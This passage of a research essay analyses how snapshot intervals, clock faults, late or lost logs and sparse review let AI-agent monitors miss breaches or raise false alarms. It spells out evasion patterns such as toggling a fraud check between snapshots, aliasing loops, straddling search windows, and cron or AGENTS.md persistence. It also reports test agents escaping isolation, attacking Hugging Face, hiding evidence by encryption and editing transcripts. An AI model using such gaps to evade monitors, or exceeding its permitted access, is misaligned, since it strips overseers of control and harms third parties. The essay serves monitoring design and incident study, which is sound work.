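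A permission prompt is a weaker signal than an alert, since most prompts concern routine actions and an alert is meant to flag a problem. But with 111 false alerts for every real one, alerts may not remain the stronger signal. If the people reviewing the refund alerts did no better than Anthropic's testers, a monitor that detects 90% of breaches would lead to action on only about 12% of breaches.

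*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as limited. In this model, a monitor that sends more actions for review can produce worse outcomes than one that sends fewer, because the reviewer is approving automatically by the time a dangerous action arrives. The result comes from a model rather than a study of people, but Anthropic's testers behaved in much the same way.

One response is to rank the alerts so that people first read those most likely to be real. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, describe a company where a single security tool raised 15,060 alerts in a week. They tested several ranking rules on eight sets of alerts. The best combination ranked a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one about 92% of the time, compared with 72% for ranking by severity alone.

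However, ranking could place alerts caused by timing faults higher. One of the rules raises an alert's score if many others concern the same machine at about the same time, and a delayed batch of records or a failed copying job would produce such a cluster. Another rule checks for a variety of alert types, which should help, since a failed copying job would mostly set off the same alert repeatedly.

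The other common response is to configure the monitor to ignore the conditions that trigger false alarms. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to a public collection of security detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later. For the refund monitor, the obvious exclusion is to ignore any payment whose ticket reads "approved" in the next copy. That would end the false alarms in case A, but the monitor would also miss a refund that the agent paid at 12:00:20, before a supervisor approved it at 12:00:50.

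## When does a timing fault hide real misbehavior?

A monitor can miss a breach even if nobody has told it to ignore anything. The records may hold no sign of the breach, or the signs may be in records that the monitor never compares. Missed breaches are hard to count because, unlike false alarms, they give a reviewer nothing to check.

### Changes between copies

Suppose the payment service has a fraud check that the agent must leave on. The agent turns it off, pays a refund that the check would have stopped, and turns it back on six seconds later. The monitor gets a copy of the service's settings every minute. Unless a copy is made during those six seconds, every copy shows the check switched on, and the refund looks ordinary.

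If the episode starts at a random moment, copies made every *T* seconds catch a state that lasts *d* seconds with

probability of detection = *d*/*T*

as long as *d* is less than *T*. A six-second change under one-minute copies has a 10% chance of detection. Copying every 20 seconds raises this to 30%, and only copies at most six seconds apart catch every such change. Slow delivery doesn't lower the chance, since a late copy still shows the check switched off.

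If the agent does this *k* times at unrelated moments, the chance that at least one copy catches it is 1 − (1 − *d*/*T*)ᵏ. For the six-second change, the chance is 52% after seven episodes and 90% after 22. But the moments may well be related, because companies often run agents on a schedule. If a job starts on the minute and always turns the check off 15 seconds later, copies made on the minute will miss every episode.

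This is an extreme case of aliasing, in which infrequent samples make a fast pattern look like a slower one or like no pattern at all. *Towards a Cost vs. Quality Sweet Spot for Monitoring Networks* (Yaseen, Arzani and colleagues, 2021) applies the Nyquist-Shannon theorem to data centers. Under the theorem, a signal with no frequency above *f*₀ can be reconstructed completely from samples taken at a rate of 2*f*₀ or more, while slower sampling causes aliasing.

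Suppose the agent runs in a loop that takes 61 seconds and turns the fraud check off for the first six. Copies are taken once a minute, so each falls one second earlier in the loop than the one before it. Six copies in a row therefore show the check off, and the next 55 show it on. An investigator would conclude that somebody turns the check off for six minutes about once an hour. The agent really turns it off for six seconds 60 times in that period, which adds up to roughly the same total time.

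The theorem fits the detection formula. If a setting is on for *d* seconds and then off for *d* seconds, a full cycle takes 2*d* seconds, so two copies per cycle means one every *d* seconds, which is the spacing at which *d*/*T* reaches 1. However, the theorem applies only to signals with a highest frequency. A processor's temperature has one because physics limits how fast it can change, but software can switch a setting off and on again in milliseconds, so no practical copying rate can catch every possible change.

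Yaseen and colleagues examined 1,613 combinations of device and measurement, such as temperature or lost network packets, at a large cloud provider. They estimated that about 11% were sampled too slowly, though they hadn't ruled out noise or corrupted data. Most of the rest were sampled faster than necessary. Their method keeps 99% of a signal's energy and treats the remainder mainly as noise, and a check that is off for six seconds a day could easily disappear into that remainder. They also argue that the most critical problems in data centers recur, so a system that adjusts its sampling rate will eventually detect them. That is less reassuring for an agent, which could do serious harm with one bad payment.

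One test for aliasing uses two sampling rates, where the faster isn't a whole multiple of the slower. If the two sets of samples contain different patterns, at least one rate is too slow. In the 61-second example, copies made every 50 seconds would show the check as off in scattered single copies instead of six in a row.

### A permission withdrawn after the last copy

In case B of the refund example, the agent pays ten seconds after a supervisor withdraws the approval. The next copy shows the withdrawal, but by then the monitor has already passed the payment. If withdrawals come at random and the agent pays *g* seconds after one, with *g* less than *T*, then

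probability of a missed violation = 1 − *g*/*T*

With *g* = 10 and *T* = 60, the monitor misses 83% of these breaches. The false-alarm rate in case A is also 83%, because both errors happen when no copy falls between the change and the payment. Slow delivery raises both rates by the same amount.

The share of breaches the monitor misses depends on how soon the agent pays after a supervisor withdraws approval. The monitor misses half of them if the delay is equally likely to be anything up to a minute, but only 5% if the range extends to ten minutes. Shorter delays seem plausible for a refund agent, since a supervisor may withdraw approval because the agent has started work on the ticket.

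### Events that fall in different windows

Many monitors search their records on a schedule, one stretch of time after another, and can miss records that arrive late. Microsoft's *Handle ingestion delay in scheduled analytics rules*, a guide to its security product Sentinel, gives an example. A rule runs every five minutes and searches for events from the last five minutes. One record arrives two minutes late. The first run takes place before the record arrives, and by the second run the event is more than five minutes old, so the search excludes it. The rule therefore never evaluates the record, even though it is complete, correctly timed and available in the database.

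If every record takes two minutes to arrive, the rule misses all events from the last two minutes of each window, or 40% of the total. A delay of five minutes or more would make it miss every event. Microsoft recommends extending the search to seven minutes and filtering by arrival time so that the rule doesn't count events twice. This works as long as the delay stays below two minutes.

Running the rule again later also helps. Google's *Understand rule detection delays* describes a rule in the company's security product that looks for two related events within 30 minutes. The events happen at 9:03 and 9:05, but the record of the 9:03 event arrives at 10:05, too late for the rule's first run. The product repeats the search about four hours after that run and finds the match at around 2 p.m., which is soon enough for an investigation but far too late to stop a refund.

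A missing time zone can make a record that arrives promptly look late. In another of Google's examples, a record of an event at 10:00 Eastern Time arrives five minutes later without a time zone. The system reads the time as UTC and treats the record as five hours late. Google's product would still evaluate it in a later run, but a rule that searches only the last five minutes, like the one in Microsoft's example, never would.

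Windows can also separate events that break a rule only when combined. Suppose one approval covers one refund, and the monitor counts the payments on each ticket in separate five-minute windows. Two payments *s* seconds apart fall into different windows with probability *s*/300. The monitor therefore misses 20% of double payments made a minute apart and all those made at least five minutes apart. Rate limits can also fail this way. If a company allows five refunds a minute and counts them by clock minute, an agent could make five in the last second of one minute and five in the first second of the next without triggering an alert.

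Even when both events fall within the same search window, gaps in the two logs can weaken their measured correlation. Longer windows reduce this problem and keep more related events together, but delay the result. Google notes that its multi-event rules can't produce a match until the full window has passed.

### Effects that appear after the agent has stopped

Some effects begin only after the agent's program has ended. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an attack that uses cron, the standard scheduler on Linux computers. An attacker asks the agent to install an hourly job, so the agent writes a script and adds it to cron's schedule. An hour later, cron runs the script, which opens a connection that gives the attacker control of the computer.

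An hour is 7,200 times as long as the half-second window of AgentSight, the recording tool described earlier. Zheng and colleagues also designed it to keep only events from the agent and the processes descended from it, which filters out a great deal of unrelated activity. But cron starts the script, and the agent didn't start cron, so AgentSight would discard the attack as background noise.

In a second demonstration, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for standing guidance. In a later session, an agent given an ordinary request followed the instruction and ran the attacker's command. The later session's transcript would show the agent doing something its user hadn't asked for, but not where the idea came from.

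Bao and colleagues traced both attacks with a tool that attaches labels to the files an agent touches. These are only two case studies, and the tool's error rates are unknown. Bao and colleagues infer from AgentSight's design that it would miss the attacks, but leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work.

Both attacks are visible at the start, since the agent has to write a file. But adding a scheduled job is normal for an agent, and whether it is harmful depends on the request behind it. A monitor that passes the file change and closes the case when the session ends won't link that change to the later connection. The refund agent could cause a similar problem by scheduling a payment for the next morning. If a supervisor withdraws the approval overnight, the breach happens when the payment goes out, with no agent running.

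### The Soei study

Khan and Kumar K S provide the best available figures on how far apart an agent's related actions can be. They ran their prototype, Soei, on every transcript of VS Code's Copilot agent on the first author's workstation from 23 April to 5 October 2026. The transcripts covered 45 sessions of real work, with 20,577 tool executions. They linked two sessions whenever one read a file that the other had last changed, and found 292 links between 24 pairs of sessions.

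The ten-minute rule recovered only six of these pairs. Only 4.5% of the links had a gap of ten minutes or less between writing a file and reusing it. The median gap was 8.8 days, so a monitor would need a window that long to cover even half of the links. The rule was rarely wrong when it did flag a pair, so a developer who checked only the flagged pairs would have thought it worked well.

These links were ordinary reuse of files, but a harmful instruction left in a file could take just as long to have an effect. If so, a company that deletes its logs after a week would often lose the record of who wrote the instruction before another session acted on it. Companies have a reason to delete logs early, though, because the logs may contain credentials. Khan and Kumar K S found text resembling passwords or access keys in 1,326 records across 16 of the 45 sessions.

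Monitors may also load only part of the logs that a company keeps. Khan and Kumar K S applied two limits like those they had found in existing tools. The first was a 24-hour limit on how far back a tool looks, which 19 of the 45 sessions exceeded, the longest lasting about 43 days. The second was a limit of 2 MiB, roughly two million characters, on how much of a transcript a tool reloads after a restart. They report that 48.1% of all transcript bytes lay beyond this limit. Elsewhere they give 48.1% as the share of bytes in the six transcripts that exceeded it, in which case nearly a third of all bytes would be lost. Either way, the lost bytes all come from the longest transcripts, where an agent has had the most opportunity to do something wrong.

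In the study, 40 of the 3,548 edits that the agent requested (1.1%) were never confirmed as successful. A monitor that records edits when they start would treat all 40 as complete. This can cause a false alarm, as in the ticket edit discussed earlier, but it can also hide a breach. If the agent turns off the fraud check and its request to turn it back on fails, the monitor would record the check as restored even though it is still off.

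Most of the study concerns unverified work. Khan and Kumar K S estimate that 23.4% of the agent's code-editing episodes ended without any check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of 322 tasks that the agent marked complete after making edits, 186 had no check in between. These figures depend heavily on what counts as a check. The first version of their classifier labeled 42.1% of episodes unverified, partly because it missed some of the ways the agent tested its work. The final version labeled 25.1% unverified, before correcting for its remaining errors.

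The study didn't measure misconduct. It didn't label any session as a breach, and an agent that skips a test may be careless without breaking any rule. The prototype could detect that a check ran but not whether it passed, and it couldn't detect tests that the developer ran by hand. All the sessions came from one developer using one product, mostly for work related to testing computer chips, so another team's gaps could be much shorter or longer. Khan and Kumar K S present their figures as pilot results, not as estimates for agents in general.

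### Transcripts that nobody reviews

A complete record is no help if the monitor never reads it. If a monitor reviews a randomly chosen fraction *f* of transcripts, the chance that it reviews one particular episode is *f*. For *k* independent episodes, the chance that it reviews at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents gives some realistic values of *f*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that summarizes the company's report of the same name, lists the sampling rates for a language model's first review of different kinds of internal traffic. The table applies the formula to four of those rates.

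| Traffic | Share reviewed | 10 episodes | 100 episodes | Episodes needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impactful tool calls by common coding agents | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% | 3 |
| Extended reasoning output with signs of tool use | 5% | 40% | 99% | 14 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 347 |
| Everything else | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 3,466 |

Some traffic had a better chance than this because a second monitor reviewed all extended reasoning output from common agent programs, though it did not see the prompts. The rates may also be out of date, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has since extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

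The formula gives the chance that the monitor reviews an episode, but the monitor may still misjudge what it reviews. If it recognizes 90% of the breaches it reviews, each *f* in the formula becomes 0.9*f*. Repeated breaches also raise the chance of detection less if they all occur in one session. If the monitor samples whole sessions at 0.2%, it has a 0.2% chance of reviewing ten breaches in the same session, compared with about a 2% chance of reviewing at least one of them if they occur in ten separate sessions.

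Random sampling works particularly badly for breaches spread across two sessions, like the one with the harmful instruction in AGENTS.md. If the monitor has to review both transcripts to recognize the breach, the chance of sampling both is *f*², which is 0.25% at a 5% sampling rate and four in a million at 0.2%.

A monitor can't detect misbehavior in records it doesn't cover, however many episodes there are. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed all calls by subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. Anthropic also scanned about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorized access but accidentally left out a set that contained another incident.

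People review far less agent activity than automated monitors do. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from the companies' own figures that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions for review. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people there review one in a million transcripts or fewer.

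The sampling formula would be too pessimistic here, because the companies don't choose these transcripts at random. Automated filters are meant to pass on the most serious cases, so a blatant breach presumably has a much better chance than one in a million of reaching a reviewer, though how much better is unclear. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how often those attacks get through the later filters to a person. Only one flag in 2,000 reaches a reviewer, so most attacks could go unread even if the monitor flags every one.

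## What do recorded incidents show?

Technology companies sometimes publish detailed reports when their clocks or logs fail, including how long the faults lasted and how many records they affected. Most of these reports do not involve AI, so they are evidence about the kinds of records that monitors rely on, and only indirectly about monitors of agents.

### Cloudflare's leap second

Timekeepers occasionally add a leap second to official time to keep it in step with the Earth's rotation. When they did this at midnight UTC on New Year's Day 2017, some clocks at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, went back by one second. Graham-Cumming's *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS* traces the resulting failure to RRDNS, a program that answers requests for websites' network addresses.

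For some requests, RRDNS had to ask another server, called a resolver. It chose between resolvers by how quickly each had answered in the past, which it measured by subtracting the start time of each lookup from the end time. Resolvers usually answered within a few milliseconds, so if the clock went back one second during a 5 ms lookup, RRDNS recorded a duration of −995 ms. A few such measurements could make a resolver's average negative. RRDNS then passed the average to a random-number function that crashes when given a negative number.

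At the peak, the fault affected about 0.2% of DNS queries to Cloudflare, and fewer than 1% of web requests returned an error. Engineers learned of the problem after ten minutes and had patched the most affected machines within 90 minutes, but the effects lasted until 06:45. A one-second clock error caused almost seven hours of failures, probably because the bad measurements stayed in the averages.

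RRDNS was monitoring the resolvers, and a clock fault misled it about resolvers that were working properly. A person reading the same records would notice that some answers seemed to arrive before the questions, but not that a three-second lookup had been recorded as taking two. Cloudflare's patch discards negative durations, so it removes only obviously impossible errors.

The same fault could reverse the logged order of a refund and its approval even if one machine logged both. If the agent issues the refund half a second after the approval and the clock goes back one second in between, the refund appears to come half a second before the approval. A counter of the machine's own steps, like Lamport's, would still give the right order.

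### Cloudflare's lost logs

Cloudflare (2024) describes a failure that destroyed records instead of misdating them. For roughly 3.5 hours on 14 November 2024, the company lost about 55% of the logs it normally sends to customers. It sends about 4.5 trillion records on a typical day, so it lost around 360 billion records if traffic was even throughout the day.

The incident began with a change to the settings that tell a forwarding program which customers' logs to send. Because of a bug, the program received a blank list, which meant that no customer wanted logs. Engineers noticed and reversed the change in under five minutes. But the program was designed to send every customer's logs if its settings were missing, so that none would be lost. Cloudflare had added this safeguard when it had far fewer customers. The next program in the chain keeps a separate queue for each customer, and it suddenly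 had about 40 times as many queues as usual. Nobody had configured its protection against this kind of overload, so it stopped responding, and engineers had to reset and restart it.

An investigator looking for the cause would have found correct settings for most of those 3.5 hours, because the faulty ones were in place for less than five minutes.

We can estimate the effect on the refund monitor by assuming that each record independently has a 55% chance of being lost. The monitor would then raise a false alarm on 55% of the proper refunds whose payment record survives, because their approval record would be missing. It would also miss 55% of improper refunds, because they would leave no payment record. The real losses were probably less evenly spread, because each customer had its own queue. Some customers may have received nearly complete logs while others received almost nothing.

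### Microsoft's missing security logs

Microsoft had a much longer failure in September 2024. According to the company's notice to customers, quoted by Business Insider, a bug in one of its "internal monitoring agents" made some of these agents malfunction when they uploaded log data between 2 and 19 September. (These agents are programs that collect logs, not AI agents.) Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* gives a later end date of 3 October, which would make the fault a month long.

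BeyondMachines' *Microsoft reports losing part of its enterprise customers' security logs* attributes the bug to an update meant to address a limit in the logging service. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it fixed the problem by rolling back a service change. The affected products included Entra, which manages sign-ins, and Sentinel, the security product whose five-minute searches we discussed earlier.

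Microsoft called the logs "partially incomplete" and doesn't appear to have published what share of them it lost. Without that figure, a customer who counted fewer failed sign-ins in September than in August couldn't tell how much of the fall was real. The services kept running, so customers couldn't infer the problem from an outage. Business Insider reported no evidence of cyberattacks from the incident, but the missing logs would have contained some of the evidence of any attack.

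According to Microsoft's review, as summarized in Ferreira's *Multiple Services*, the company detected the bug on 5 September, three days after it began, and then put in place a temporary workaround that could delay the delivery of logs. A customer's monitor may therefore have had missing records at first, then a mixture of missing and late ones. A rule that searches only the last five minutes would miss both kinds.

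Logs sometimes record an event but omit its outcome. Graphisoft's *Microsoft Incident* (2024) reposts a Microsoft notice about sign-ins that used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code. Because of a configuration change, some customers' logs omitted the final error result of some attempts for 40 days in June and July 2024. A monitor could have known that somebody tried to sign in but not that the attempt had failed, much like the refused ticket edit in the earlier table.

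### Gaps in 2025 and 2026

The log failure most relevant to AI agents involved Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building them. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that four administrative actions left no record in the audit log, although Microsoft's documentation lists them as logged. The four were changing an agent's sign-in settings, changing its conversation logging, sharing the agent, and publishing it. The gap lasted from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025.

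Thirty minutes after Datadog made its test changes, only two types of related record had appeared. To rule out late delivery, Datadog waited 24 hours, the standard allowance for delays in this log, and found nothing more.

By mid-October all four changes were producing records, but two failed again when Datadog repeated the test in November. In later tests those two produced records occasionally or not at all. In March 2026 Microsoft replied that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. An intermittent gap is in one way worse than a complete one, because a company may conclude from a single successful test that its log works.

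A monitor that relied on this log would have concluded that nobody had changed the agent. Regular copies of the agent's settings could have shown that a setting changed between two copies, but not who changed it or exactly when. The study covers changes that people make to agents and doesn't measure how often the agents' own actions go unrecorded.

WatchGuard's *2026-01-24* (2026) describes a shorter failure at a security company that monitors its customers' systems. A background task that delivers Microsoft 365 records to its monitoring service stopped working properly at 15:00 UTC on Saturday 24 January, and WatchGuard fixed it 56.5 hours later, at 23:30 on Monday. Only some of the service's detections depended on those records, though WatchGuard doesn't give a percentage. Microsoft's built-in alerts kept working.

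All of these incidents except the leap second were failures to record or deliver information, which more accurate clocks wouldn't have prevented. At least three followed an operator's change to its own systems: Cloudflare's new settings, Microsoft's September update and the configuration change that removed the sign-in results.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet, but they got out through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. They also used Artifactory to leave messages for one another, which OpenAI hadn't intended.

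OpenAI had noticed related behavior several times before it discovered the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
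| 5 July | An alert after an outage, which led responders to signs that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI took that copy of Artifactory offline and blocked the known weaknesses, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity linked to Artifactory | OpenAI stopped the tests, and connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July |

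The June alert is the most informative of these. Responders had the relevant records and joined them correctly, since they worked out that test agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. But they misjudged how serious the activity was and decided that the run could continue. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a late record or a wrong clock. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

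The 5 July alert did lead to action, but responders dealt with the compromised software and missed the significance of the agents' communication. The 19 July alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and it concerned the agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI also ran the evaluations without a monitor it already had, the automatic reviewer from its coding product. After the incident, it ran the reviewer on some of the agents' runs and found in preliminary tests that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI tested the reviewer on runs it already knew were harmful, so the tests don't show how many false alarms it would have raised on ordinary research.

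### Matching two companies' records

The two companies linked their investigations by the contents of their records. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer and asked whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same outside storage account. These matches were much stronger evidence of a connection than the fact that both companies had security alerts in the same month.

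Hugging Face then had to match the agents' actions to their effects. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary of its reconstruction. The agents had taken over a computing environment belonging to another company's customer and used it as a base. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that environment. It used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters. It mapped the actions to the commands the agents had run and compared them with its own platform logs, mainly from the systems that process datasets.

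This gave Hugging Face records from both sides, which the victim of an attack often lacks. The agents' logs showed what they had tried to do, and the platform's logs showed what had happened as a result. The 17,600 actions are only those Hugging Face could recover, and the agents may have taken many more. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions tens of thousands of automated actions but describes an action log of just over 17,000 events.

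The actions weren't evenly spread. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 7,677 of them on 11 July alone, an average of one every 11 seconds. At that rate, if two clocks were 200 ms apart, as in the earlier example, only about one action in 28 would be too close to another to put in order. The proportion would be higher in practice because agents act in bursts. Hugging Face's published timeline gives times to the minute, according to noze, and an average minute on 11 July contained about five actions, so readers can't order all the actions from the published times. The underlying logs may be more precise.

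Ordinary searches of the logs missed some of the evidence because the agents had encrypted it. According to noze, a simple search found only a quarter of the exposed credentials that investigators recovered after working out the encryption. A monitor could have received all of these records on time, with accurate timestamps, and still missed what they contained.

Hugging Face used a language model to decode the material and rebuild the timeline. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. It then switched to an open model on its own computers and finished the work in hours. It says this work would usually take days.

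### Why Hugging Face didn't react sooner

According to noze, several layers of Hugging Face's own defenses also raised alerts during the attack, but the alerts were rated less severe than they should have been, and nobody combined them into one picture at the time. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports the company's explanation that its staff had to pick out the one route that worked from thousands of failed attempts.

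Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and according to its disclosure, correlating those alerts eventually revealed the intrusion. The busiest day, 11 July, was a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have slowed the response.

The length of the delay depends on which event it is measured from. The recovered actions span about four and a half days, but the early ones took place outside Hugging Face, where it couldn't have detected them. According to METR's investigation, an agent first managed to read files from one of Hugging Face's servers at about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, about 58 hours before the last recorded action. That delay was still too long, since by OpenAI's calculation the agents went from running commands in one part of Hugging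 Face's system to administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Even a daily review could easily have come too late.

These accounts point to alerts with the wrong severity and a failure to connect them. The problem resembles the alert fatigue described earlier. Mismatched timestamps could have made the alerts harder to connect, but there is no evidence that they did.

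### METR's reconstructed timestamps

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident from the agents' side. Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board.

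Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face's summary, based mostly on records of actions, describes a single agent trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

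The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, which made it hard to put events in order. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues therefore estimated them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. They consider the method reasonably well validated but warn that the times in their graphs may contain small errors.

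Twenty checks can't rule out occasional large errors. Even if OpenAI had chosen the 20 at random and all had matched, up to 14% of the estimated times could still be badly wrong (at 95% confidence).

Small timing errors make little difference to the main findings. For example, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July, and shifting some actions by a few minutes wouldn't change that. The errors matter more for working out which of two agents acted first. Agents posted about ten messages a minute on average, so if a message's estimated time could be off by a minute in either direction, its order relative to about 20 other messages would be uncertain.

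Wijk and colleagues quote two messages about how to cheat on the test, but they don't know when agents posted them. The messages come from a less popular message board that agents had started about five hours before the main one. Agents could still have posted them after the main board started, so anyone who assumed that messages on the older board were older could get the history of the idea wrong.

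This timing problem in the AI agents' records arose when investigators tried to reconstruct the incident. It doesn't explain why OpenAI failed to stop the agents in June or July.

### Missing data and return visits

Wijk and colleagues planned to spend only two days at OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July. They returned on 5 and 6 August to clarify how OpenAI had put the data together and to run more experiments. They returned again on 15 and 16 August, when OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts to fill gaps they had pointed out.

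For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection probably made attacks seem more common among the agents than they were. For the third visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected because the agents had interacted with the main message board. This set was better for estimating how many of the board's users joined the attack, but it still couldn't show how common such behavior was among the tens of thousands of agents in the tests.

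To check how complete their data were, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset, and an unknown number seemed to end early. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. With a sample of 100, an estimate of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

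Missing a tenth of the activity casts little doubt on findings that involve hundreds of agents. It matters more for claims that something never happened, and the investigators are suitably cautious about those. They also found that agents had made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts, whereas OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see.

A sudden drop in activity shows why it helps to have more than one source. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think an outside process probably ended the runs. The drop was probably real and not a gap in the transcripts, some of which end early, because two other sources also show a fall. Activity on the message board decreased, and the daily figures from Hugging Face's reconstruction show 3,892 actions on 12 July,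 about half as many as the day before.

The analysis also introduced errors. Most transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do much of the reading. One of these agents missed a large amount of data when it prepared an early graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception by these agents but couldn't rule it out.

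### Anthropic's late reviews

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its past evaluations and found incidents in runs dating from April. It had therefore held records of those runs for at least 12 weeks before the search began. Until then, it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

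The earlier sampling formula shows that a company that reviews few of its transcripts can easily miss an incident, even when every record is complete and correctly timed. Anthropic also accidentally left a set of transcripts out of its search. Both problems concern which records Anthropic examined and when, and neither is evidence of a fault in the timestamps.

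## How can an investigator tell an artifact from misbehavior?

Changing how events are recorded should change a sampling artifact but leave a real breach in place. An investigator can test for this in several ways, though no single test is conclusive. Before testing, it helps to write down the suspected fault, such as a slow clock or a late copy, and what the logs should show if it occurred, because a vague "logging problem" can explain almost anything.

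### Vary the recording interval

Suppose the agent pays 1,000 refunds, ten without approval and the other 990 ten seconds after approval. By the false-alarm formula given earlier, more frequent copies remove the false alarms in case A, but the ten refunds that nobody ever approved stay flagged however often copies are made.

| Time between copies | Proper refunds flagged | Breaches flagged | All flags |
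|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 825 | 10 | 835 |
| 20 seconds | 495 | 10 | 505 |
| 10 seconds | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A steep fall favors an artifact, and the flags that remain at the shortest interval favor misbehavior.

The investigator can't go back and copy last month's tickets more often, but can shorten the interval from now on and see how new alerts behave, or thin out the old copies. Discarding every second copy raises the total number of alerts from 835 to about 918. This increase shows that the interval matters, but it doesn't show how many breaches there are, because 505 real breaches plus 495 proper refunds paid after 20 seconds would produce the same two totals.

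Economists run a similar test with a volatility signature plot, which shows how much a price seems to vary at different sampling intervals. *Modeling microstructure noise with mutually exciting point processes* (2011) explains that the line should be flat, but noise makes it rise at short intervals. For Mitsubishi shares, *Analysis of Realized Volatility in Two Trading Sessions* (2013) fits the measured variance at interval *Δ* with *a*₀(1 + *a*₁/*Δ*), where *a*₀ is the true variance. The line seems to level off at intervals of around five to ten minutes. *To be or not to be* (2024) adds a band of two standard errors around each point. This is useful for anyone with few alerts, since a fall from eight alerts to five could easily be chance.

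Frequent sampling makes the artifact larger in those plots, but it can also remove an artifact. Christensen, Oomen and Podolskij (2014), in *Fact or friction*, found that sudden jumps seemed to make up about 10% of price variation at coarse intervals but only about 1% in records of individual trades. Five-minute data from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 seem to contain several large jumps, while the trade-by-trade data show a very fast but mostly continuous move. The crash was real, even though the coarse data misrepresented how prices moved. Similarly, an alert that changes with the sampling interval may be wrong about the details of a real event.

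More frequent copying can also produce more alerts by catching real breaches that slower copying missed, such as the fraud check that was off for six seconds. False alarms from a wrong clock persist at every copying interval, so an investigator using this test can mistake them for real breaches.

### Shift one log in time

If one clock was wrong by a constant amount, shifting every timestamp in its log by that amount should remove the false violations. In the earlier example, the payment clock was 15 seconds slow, so adding 15 seconds moves the payment from 12:00:05 to 12:00:20, after its approval. If a single plausible offset removes all the violations and also makes the log's harmless records fit better, that is evidence of an artifact. Violations that remain at every plausible offset, or that each need a different one, are evidence of misbehavior.

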